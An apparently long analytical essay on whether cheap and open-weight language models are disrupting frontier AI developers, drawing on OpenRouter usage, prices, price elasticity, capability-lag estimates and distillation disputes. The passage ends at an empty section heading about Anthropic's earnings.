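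Buyers who needed only a certain score should have switched to open models for a saving of that size, yet closed models still handled most of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may not measure some abilities that matter to buyers. Buyers may also value open models less because of privacy worries, a less familiar brand or weaker customer support. Either explanation weakens the case for overshoot, because a cheap model that matches a frontier model on benchmarks may still fall short of what the buyer requires.

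Prices and use across individual models support the same conclusion. In *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) calculated what customers paid after discounts for repeated text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, five times as much as one of DeepSeek's V3 models, yet it processed about twice as many tokens. Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B cost five cents but processed about one nine-thousandth as many tokens as Claude. Adner's minimum requirement would explain this, since buyers have no use for a model that cannot do the job, however low its price. GPT-5 Pro, at about $35, also had little use, though it was new at the time.

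### Which uses need the best models

OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests by subject, so Demirer and colleagues could compare the models people chose for different kinds of work. In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, the models' average index score was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues also list role-play among the uses where much weaker models dominate.

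Even in programming, much of the work went to models that were not the best available. Demirer and colleagues describe programmers as relying on models close to the frontier, and programmers are closer to it than translators, but their average of 0.51 is well below 0.7. The index's users also acknowledge that a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 may be worth far more or far less to a buyer than a rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

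Prices varied more than scores. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine optimisation (helping websites rank higher in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low price for legal work is surprising because legal mistakes can be expensive. Perhaps these customers were sorting documents rather than drafting contracts, but the categories are too broad to tell. The average price for a subject is therefore a poor guide to how capable a model its hardest tasks require.

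Role-play is the clearest candidate for a use where frontier models exceed what buyers need. Aubakirova and colleagues found that it used nearly as many tokens as programming at a below-average price, and that role-play and storytelling made up more than half of all use of open models. These users may care more about a model's style than its ability to solve equations. Translation and trivia are also cheap, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that adequate models for them have become a commodity. Cheap and specialised models therefore have a real foothold, though much of it is in work for which buyers never paid frontier prices.

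### Buyers who keep upgrading

Buyers' needs can grow even while the best models exceed them. If those needs had stayed the same, falling prices should have cut buyers' bills. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price customers paid, weighted by tokens, was fairly stable in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

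The median index score of the models buyers used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version concludes that companies used the falling prices to buy better AI as well as cheaper AI. It compares this to personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their capabilities rose enormously, in a passage that the blogger asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

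Buyers' choices are the best evidence that frontier models do not generally exceed what buyers need. By 2025, buyers could get the quality of 2023's GPT-4 for almost nothing, but the typical token went to a model that scored nearly twice as high. Anthropic's customers also moved to the newer model when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of the old model fell almost as much as use of the new one rose, and use of rival models changed little.

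One reason for caution is that the average covers a changing mix of work. Suppose programmers always pay $2 per million tokens and translators always pay $0.20. If programming grows from a quarter of all tokens to half, the average price rises from $0.65 to $1.10, even though nobody has upgraded. Growth in programming could therefore hide falling prices within each kind of work. It would also raise the median score.

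Customers can also upgrade without wanting a more capable model. Developers often launch a new model at its predecessor's price, so customers who switch get the extra ability free. Even for translation, the least demanding use with a reported score, the average is above GPT-4's 0.24, but this may only mean that cheap models have improved. In MIT Sloan Management Review, the test of overshoot was whether customers pay more for an improved product. The upgrade to Claude 3.7 does not by itself show that they do. Customers' decision to keep paying Anthropic's prices when far cheaper models were available comes closer to showing it.

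Most customers also bought models well below the frontier. At the end of 2025, 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Demirer and colleagues infer that for many uses the best models were not worth their higher price, and they report a similar pattern on Azure. The two findings are compatible if buyers switch to better models when those models fall to a price they are used to paying. A cheap model can win these buyers but will lose them if it stops improving.

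Some satisfied buyers are slower to start choosing on price than Adner's account implies. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked users by the month they first tried a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among later starters. Aubakirova and colleagues think these models were the first to solve a problem the users had, and that the users then built their systems around them. This is plausible, but they had no access to the text of users' requests, so they could not confirm why people stayed.

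By mid-2026 some large buyers were paying more attention to cost. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reported that companies such as Uber and Amazon were limiting AI use to reduce their token bills, after a period in which technology workers had used it freely. This could be the start of the shift to price that Adner described, but the companies could also just be cutting waste, since they can lower their bills by sending fewer requests to the same frontier model.

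### Why two estimates of price sensitivity differ

If buyers have more performance than they need, a lower price should attract them strongly. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% rise in price. An elasticity of −1 means a 10% price cut goes with about 10% more use. Estimates from two studies of OpenRouter differ widely, and a third estimate, from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), falls between them.

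| Study | What it compares | Extra use with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, from the cheapest to the most expensive | 0.5–0.7% |
| Lisk | One developer's models in one tier, such as its flagships, as their average price changes | About 8% |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open model at different hosting companies | About 11% |

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its price and found a nearly flat trend line. But expensive models are usually better, which attracts more use and offsets the effect of their higher prices. If a strong model costs $10 and processes 100 million tokens, and a weak one costs $1 and processes 115 million, a line through the two implies that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.6% more use. That doesn't show how many customers the strong model would gain if its developer cut the price to $9 and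 changed nothing else. Aubakirova and colleagues make no claim about cause, but they do interpret the flat line as a sign that frontier developers can charge high prices for important work.

Demirer and colleagues removed differences in quality by looking at open models that several companies host. Simplified, their calculation is:

ln(daily tokens) = b × ln(price) + speed and other features of the service + fixed effects

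A fixed effect is a separate adjustment for each model, host or day that accounts for how popular it generally is. With fixed effects for the date alone, b was −0.55. Adding one for each model moved b to −1.08, so differences between models had hidden about half of its size. b was −1.11 in the strictest version, which compares hosts of the same model on the same day and allows for each host's usual popularity with that model.

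That figure measures how readily customers move between hosts that offer an identical model. A host that cuts its price by 10% takes most of its new business from other hosts, so total demand for AI would rise by much less than 11%. Part of the response may come from OpenRouter's own software, which picks cheaper hosts more often when customers let it choose. The two results are compatible because people may shop around for the cheapest copy of a DeepSeek model and still refuse to replace Claude with it.

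Neither result shows whether buyers would accept a worse model to save money, as overshoot requires. Lisk, a student at New York University, came closer by estimating how use of one product changes when another's price changes. He sorted 53 models into 20 products by developer and tier, using data from August 2025 to February 2026. When a product's price rose by 10%, use of a typical product in the same group (open or closed) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a typical product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%.

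If this is right, buyers of closed models mostly consider other closed models when prices change, and a cheap open model puts little pressure on Claude. But individual models' prices hardly moved in this period, so Lisk had to use the average price of each product, which also changes when customers switch between the models within it. He also decided in advance to divide the market into open and closed models, though a division into strong and weak models might have fitted equally well. The estimates cover week-to-week responses, so they would not capture a company that needs six months to replace its supplier.

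### When a better model is worth its price

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that buyers care less about the cost per token than about the cost of a successful outcome. Whether a particular buyer has more performance than needed then becomes a calculation. Let p be the chance that a model completes a task, w the value of success, f the cost of a failure and c the price of the attempt. The buyer can expect to gain:

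p × w − (1 − p) × f − c

Write F for the frontier model and C for the cheap one. Subtracting the cheap model's expected gain from the frontier model's shows that the frontier model is the better purchase when:

(pF − pC) × (w + f) > cF − cC

The stake, w + f, is the difference in value between succeeding and failing. The frontier model is worth its extra cost if the stake multiplied by the improvement in the chance of success exceeds the difference in price.

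Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and errors at different steps are independent. A frontier model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes the task with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A cheap model that is 99% reliable at each step completes it only about 37% of the time. If the attempts cost $5 and $0.50, the frontier model is the better choice when completing the task is worth more than $4.50 ÷ 0.24, or about $19. For a programming job that would save a developer an hour's work, it is easily the better choice, even at ten times the price.

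The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths, with the same prices per step. All the prices and reliabilities are invented for illustration.

| Steps | Frontier model succeeds | Cheap model succeeds | Extra cost of frontier model | Break-even stake | Break-even stake per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99% | $0.045 | $9 | $9.00 |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | $0.45 | $10 | $0.96 |
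| 100 | 61% | 37% | $4.50 | $19 | $0.19 |
| 500 | 8% | 0.7% | $22.50 | $300 | $0.60 |

Filing one email is a single step, and a mistake might cost a few cents of someone's time. The cheap model makes twice as many errors, but the buyer would need $9 at stake to justify paying for the frontier model, so this is overshoot in Adner's sense. For a 100-step job, the break-even stake is only about twice as high, but the job will often be worth far more than twice as much. If each step adds $0.50 to the stake, the cheap model is the better choice for jobs of 1 or 10 steps, and the frontier model for jobs of 100. The same customer can therefore have too much performance for one task and too little for another.

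At 500 steps both models nearly always fail, so the better one's advantage shrinks again. The formula shows only which of the two models is better, not whether the task is worth attempting. If a failure costs the buyer $9 and a success is worth $10, the stake is $19, but the buyer would lose money on the 100-step task with either model.

The most serious objection to the example is that buyers can try again. Ten attempts with the cheap model cost the same $5 as one with the frontier model, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. A programmer with a reliable automatic test could keep the attempt that passes. The frontier model's advantage is therefore greatest where people have to check the results themselves, where a failed attempt does damage, or where the cheap model keeps making the same mistake. Real agents can also notice and correct some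 of their errors, so the chance of success may fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the example assumes.

Suppose both models in the example improve and make errors a tenth as often, so that the frontier model is 99.95% reliable at each step and the cheap one 99.9%, while prices stay the same. On the 100-step task they now succeed about 95% and 90% of the time, and the break-even stake rises from $19 to $97. Many buyers who needed the frontier model before would now do better with the cheap one. But on a 1,000-step task, the two models succeed about 61% and 37% of the time, as they did on 100 steps before the improvement. Frontier developers would therefore still have customers, as long as buyers keep finding longer tasks worth paying for.

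## Whether cheap models keep catching up, and what a finished task costs

Cheap models can disrupt frontier systems from below only if they keep improving and stay cheap. Between May and July 2026, three organisations estimated how far challengers trailed the frontier. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put Chinese models about eight months behind American ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks.

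### How the three lags are computed

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, which averaged four months. The test is lenient because Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

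Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached in November 2025. The uncertainty around Kimi K2.6's score ran from about 148 to 159, so it could still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the lenient test. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

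The gap in ability also looks larger than four months suggests. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, choosing the values that best fit this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

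CAISI reports ability on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

UK AISI matched GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

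### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on PortBench, a set of unpublished programming tasks that CAISI wrote, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train towards published tests, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its estimate may therefore be too low.

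According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models that were only two months old. But the Council on Foreign Relations quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as conceding a lag of three to six months.

Practice on published questions can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking problems, scoring 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. Easy tests also hide differences, since two models that both score near 100% look equal even if one is more capable.

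High scores also make the challengers look closer to the frontier in a more optimistic estimate. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in 2026. The 3% comes from comparing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. However, DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. Neither the 3% nor the 14% shows how many months DeepSeek needs to catch up.

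Later estimates of the gap in months mostly fall within the original range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The apparent narrowing from eight months may reflect a change in tests, because the later assessment lists none of abstract reasoning, an area where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for hacking ability. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

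These figures show no clear trend. UK AISI's estimate was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since fallen, while Epoch AI's general estimate has risen slightly from three months. Open models probably trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months and are improving about as fast.

Nobody can measure how long a follower takes to reach a level it has not reached yet, which weakens all of these lag estimates. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

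Some evidence suggests that a cheaper model soon caught up with Mythos Preview in one skill. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites a September finding by an American frontier developer. It found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into software, about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The finding covers only that skill, and the developer competes with Z.ai. But if it is right, even a large advance at the frontier gave a lead of only a few months.

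### Kimi K3 near the frontier and far from it

Kimi K3 shows how much a model's lag behind the frontier can depend on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model, at its July release, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Taboga notes that it came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos.

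Kimi K3's hacking results were much weaker. In the 32-step network attack, run jointly by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

Its high overall ranking did not last long either. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported in mid-September that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. A customer who wanted one of the three best models would have had to switch within two months.

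### How long buyers wait for a cheap model

A constant lag is enough for a buyer whose needs stay the same. If those needs grow, the cheap model has to chase them, and it gains on them only as fast as the frontier outpaces them. For a buyer who needs the best model available today, and assuming steady growth, the wait is:

wait = lag ÷ (1 − growth of the buyer's needs ÷ growth of the frontier)

| Growth of the buyer's needs | Wait with a four-month lag | Wait with an eight-month lag |
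|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half as fast as the frontier | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters as fast | 16 months | 32 months |
| Nine-tenths as fast | 40 months | 80 months |
| As fast as the frontier | Never | Never |

Switching between Epoch AI's estimate and CAISI's changes the wait by a factor of two, but faster-growing needs can multiply it by ten or make it endless. A company that uses AI only to file emails is in the first row. A software company that hands over longer jobs with each new model may be in one of the last two. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers moved to much better models during 2025, which suggests that many buyers are below the first row, though falling prices also encouraged them to upgrade.

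For a buyer in the last row, only the distance to today's best model matters. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with an index score of 51, but Fable 5 had already reached 60.

If the frontier speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. With a six-month lag, a frontier that gains one point a month is six points ahead. If it gains two points a month, it is 12 points ahead, and followers have to improve twice as fast to keep the lag constant.

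### Whether the followers could climb alone

Chinese developers may owe some of their speed to the models they are trying to match. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their own models on Claude's outputs. MiniMax made over 13 million of the 16 million disputed exchanges with Claude and focused on coding agents and tool use, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. It linked other accounts to Moonshot AI by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and said Moonshot AI later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

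Just Security reports that OpenAI separately complained to the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

At first these claims came only from competitors. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee now says federal investigations found that proxy networks and fake accounts were used.

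The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, but the accusers are business competitors and a rival government, and nobody has publicly proved the accusations. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. Fortune (2026) presented the dispute as partly about what counts as standard industry practice.

Even if all the accusations are true, copying may explain only part of the cheap models' gains. MiniMax made more than three-quarters of the alleged exchanges, yet Moonshot AI built the model that came closest to the frontier. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from training on questions whose answers a program could check, without another company's answers. But a few million good exchanges could still make a real difference, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in the later training of R1.

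Copying may work least well for long tasks because, as Taboga argues, the copy may have no example of how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error on a share ε of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors. If the steps are independent and any unrepaired error ruins the task, its chance of completing T steps is:

(1 − ε × (1 − r))ᵀ

A model that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs half of them, it completes the task 61% of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, 90% of the time. Two models with equally low error rates on short questions could therefore perform very differently on long tasks.

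Test results give this argument mixed support. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. But UK AISI says it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Kimi K3's strong result on long business projects also counts against the idea that followers fail at long tasks in general. American developers may instead have trained their models more heavily on hacking.

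The crackdown on distillation should provide a better test. If American developers block most of the copying and the lag then grows well beyond eight months, copying was probably important. If the lag stays about the same, the followers can make most of their progress without copying.

### From token prices to finished work

Entrants must also stay cheap, and prices per token make them look cheaper than they are. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter's Justin Summerville said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less, but the saving on finished work can be much smaller. Taboga gives the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis index on several models.

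| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on it cost only 29% less. This is partly because its input price was only 40% lower and partly because it used more tokens. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million output tokens, while the median model generated about 63 million. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million, its output cost about $1,950, while the median amount would have cost $945.

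The cost of the tests includes wrong answers, so it is not quite a cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the index, so Kimi K3's saving per success is somewhat smaller than 29%. Kimi K3 was also slower, generating 33 tokens a second against GPT-5.6 Sol's 69, so a 10,000-token answer would take about five minutes instead of two and a half. The delay matters little for overnight work, but a programmer waiting for each answer would notice it.

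UK AISI comes closer to measuring the cost of a finished task, because it compared pairs of models only on hacking tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These savings are large, but the comparison excludes every task that the cheap model failed or solved only some of the time, and a buyer would have to pay for retries and checking on those tasks.

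The saving also depends on which closed model the buyer would otherwise choose. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar measured ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A company that moves simple work from Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro may save a lot, but if GPT-5.4 mini could have done the same work, the company could have saved most of that money without leaving the incumbents.

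Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends on the kind of work, even if both use the same number of tokens. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, and OpenAI charged $0.75. For text that the model had recently processed and stored, DeepSeek charged about 1.5 cents per million tokens and OpenAI charged 7.5 cents. Output cost $3.48 per million tokens from DeepSeek and $4.50 from OpenAI. Summarising a new document of 100,000 tokens in 1,000 tokens would cost about 18 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent, however, repeatedly rereads the record of what it has done. If it reread 5 million stored tokens, took in 100,000 new ones and wrote 50,000, the bill would be about 42 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 68 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

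These figures suggest that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen very quickly, which benefits buyers whose needs stay the same. Tasks that cost $12.50 each with the leading model of November 2025 cost 28 cents with an open model five months later. But the best available model has become more expensive to use, so buyers who always want it may see their bills rise. Fable 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June 2026, cost 50% more to run through the same tests.

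### Whether entrants stay cheap as they climb

Kimi K3 was far more expensive than earlier Chinese models. Testing it cost 3.4 times as much as testing GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, and it scored 57 on the index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek, by contrast, has stayed cheap and further behind. In July, UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19. The same run would have cost more at the lowest rate CAISI listed in the spring, so DeepSeek had apparently cut its prices.

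Higher prices are compatible with disruption. Minimills moved from reinforcing bar to structural beams because beams earned them more money. The theory requires the entrant to make the better product at a lower cost than the incumbent, and Kimi K3's price doesn't reveal its cost. Moonshot AI might have charged $15 because such a large model is expensive to run, because customers would pay it, or because it had too few chips to serve everyone who would want a cheaper model. In the first case, Moonshot has no cost advantage to take upmarket and is an ordinary competitor. In the other two, it could cut its price later.

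Because Kimi K3's weights are open, other companies can host it and compete on price, which should eventually help show whether Moonshot AI's price reflects the cost of running the model. If they can profitably charge much less than $15 per million tokens, Moonshot AI's price was mostly a choice. However, the House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Either the licence terms or the restrictions would weaken the competition that has kept the price of open models close to the cost of running them.

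Low prices may also depend on state support and investors' money. The committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive support from state investment funds and subsidised computing. In Mint's report, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence says China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, partly because of a price war. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI, but its market value had reached about $65 billion by July 2026. So it can raise money from investors for new models long before customers pay for them.

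A subsidised entrant can still take customers from OpenAI. The committee argues this by comparing Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee is arguing for government action, so it has reason to stress the danger, but subsidised companies can enter a market this way. Unlike the minimills' advantage, theirs lasts only as long as investors or the state keep paying for it.

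GLM-5.2 fits the pattern of low-end disruption better than Kimi K3 does. It was about six months behind, and testing it cost an eighth as much as testing Fable 5. But the cheapest model in Taboga's comparison was Grok 4.5, a closed American model that performed only slightly below the leaders, so buyers did not need a Chinese or open-weight model to get cheap, capable AI.

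## Whether frontier developers retreat or respond

Disruption theory predicts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will leave cheap work to companies such as DeepSeek and later lose their better-paying customers too. By July 2026, cheap models had taken most of the traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace behind much of the public data on model choice. OpenAI responded by repeatedly cutting its prices. Anthropic stayed mostly at the expensive end of the market, and its revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year.

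### Who gained use on OpenRouter

Closed models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues report that open models processed about 27% on average between November 2024 and November 2025, and about a third by the end of that period. Nagle and Yue put the open models' share at 21% for May to September 2025.

Taboga extends the record into 2026 for the closed models of the American developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table's last column comes from subtracting his figures.

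| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four developers (trillions) | Their share | Everything else (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four developers' share was almost the same a year after R1's release. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, and even then their weekly tokens almost tripled. Weekly tokens for all other models grew nearly sixteenfold. The last column includes closed models from other developers as well as the open models that OpenAI and Google publish, so it is not a count of open models.

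Other counts group models by country. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of OpenRouter's data by the French business site Journal du Net, found that Chinese models overtook American ones around 19 March 2026 and reached almost two-thirds of use in July. Free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so giveaways explain little of the rise. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports lower shares for Chinese models, with an average of 11% in 2025, then more than 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and a peak of 46%. Its article is about American companies, which may explain the difference, though it is unclear whether the figures exclude customers elsewhere. More than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, so Chinese models' share of total use is a poor guide to what American firms buy.

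Some headline figures for Chinese models' market share leave out much of the usage even on OpenRouter. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* claims in its title that Chinese models had captured 61% of the global market in February 2026, but the figure covers only OpenRouter's ten most popular models. Those ten processed 8.7 trillion tokens a week, and the Chinese models among them accounted for 5.3 trillion. OpenRouter's weekly total was 12.1 trillion, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of it.

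The shift continued into the autumn. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of them, or 31%. The article gives totals of 111 trillion for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, but these appear to cover only the nine most used models. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the traffic, and American models had above 9%.

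### Converting tokens into spending

A token processed by a frontier model usually brings in far more money than one processed by an open model. If closed models have a share s of tokens and cost k times as much per token as the others, their share of spending is:

spending share = (s × k) ÷ (s × k + 1 − s)

Nagle and Yue found average prices of $1.86 per million input tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones in summer 2025, a ratio of about eight. Elsewhere in the paper they say closed models cost six times as much, a figure from a separate weekly comparison in which open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones. Their revenue estimates, which also count output tokens, imply a ratio of about six too, because open models had 21% of tokens but only 4% of revenue.

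The next table applies the formula to closed models' 80% share of tokens in mid-2025 and to the four developers' 23% share in July 2026.

| Price ratio | Spending share with 80% of tokens | Spending share with 23% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 47% |
| 6 | 96% | 64% |
| 8.1 | 97% | 71% |
| 20 | 99% | 86% |

These are illustrations, since nobody has published the price ratio for July 2026. Taboga also warns that the two token shares measure different things, because the 80% includes every closed model and the 23% includes only those of four developers. Still, the incumbents probably kept more than half of the spending on OpenRouter, even though more than three-quarters of the tokens went to other models. Their share of spending would have fallen below half only if the price ratio had dropped to about three.

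Growth in total spending matters as much as each developer's share of it. At the 2025 prices, the four developers' tokens would have been worth $8.6 million a week in January 2026 and $24.5 million a week in July, while all other tokens would have risen from $0.7 million to $10.3 million. The four developers' share of spending would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points, but they would still have received over 60% of the increase.

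Rankings by tokens do not reflect revenue. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* ranked DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash first for the week of 5 to 11 October, with 41 trillion tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 eighth, with 5 trillion. At the average prices of 2025, each would have brought in a little over $9 million.

### Buyers who could have switched, and one that did

Nagle and Yue thought many customers were overpaying in 2025. For each closed model in use that summer, they looked for an open one that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions by 75% to 67% and cost $0.18 per million tokens, against $2.00. They estimated that switching to the open model wherever one met both tests would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 70%, and extrapolated this to a saving of $24.8 billion a year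 across the whole market.

The $24.8 billion is a rough upper estimate of what buyers could have saved by switching to cheaper models. It is based only on price and one test score, and is extrapolated from a sample of about 1% of the market. Customers who stayed with GPT-4.1 may have had instructions already tested on it, a signed contract or worries about a Chinese supplier. But the figure indicates how much business cheap models could win if those obstacles weakened, as some evidently did in 2026.

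Lindy, whose assistants manage email and calendars, moved all of its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek-V4 and says it saved millions of dollars. NPR reports that Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, costing more than the salaries of over two dozen employees. NPR, which receives funding from Anthropic, also cites a Bloomberg report that Airbnb relied on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025.

Lindy's case fits the pattern of low-end disruption better than most of the usage figures do. The company was already paying an incumbent, judged a cheaper model good enough, and runs assistants that do much the same work each month.

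Lindy, which could save millions by leaving Anthropic, was probably typical of the high-spending customers on which Anthropic depends. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* reports that about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year provided $12 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first half of 2026, an average of about $1 million each. But this group also includes more than half of the Fortune 500, and a large bank or manufacturer would find it harder than a small startup to replace its supplier.

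### What Anthropic earned meanwhile

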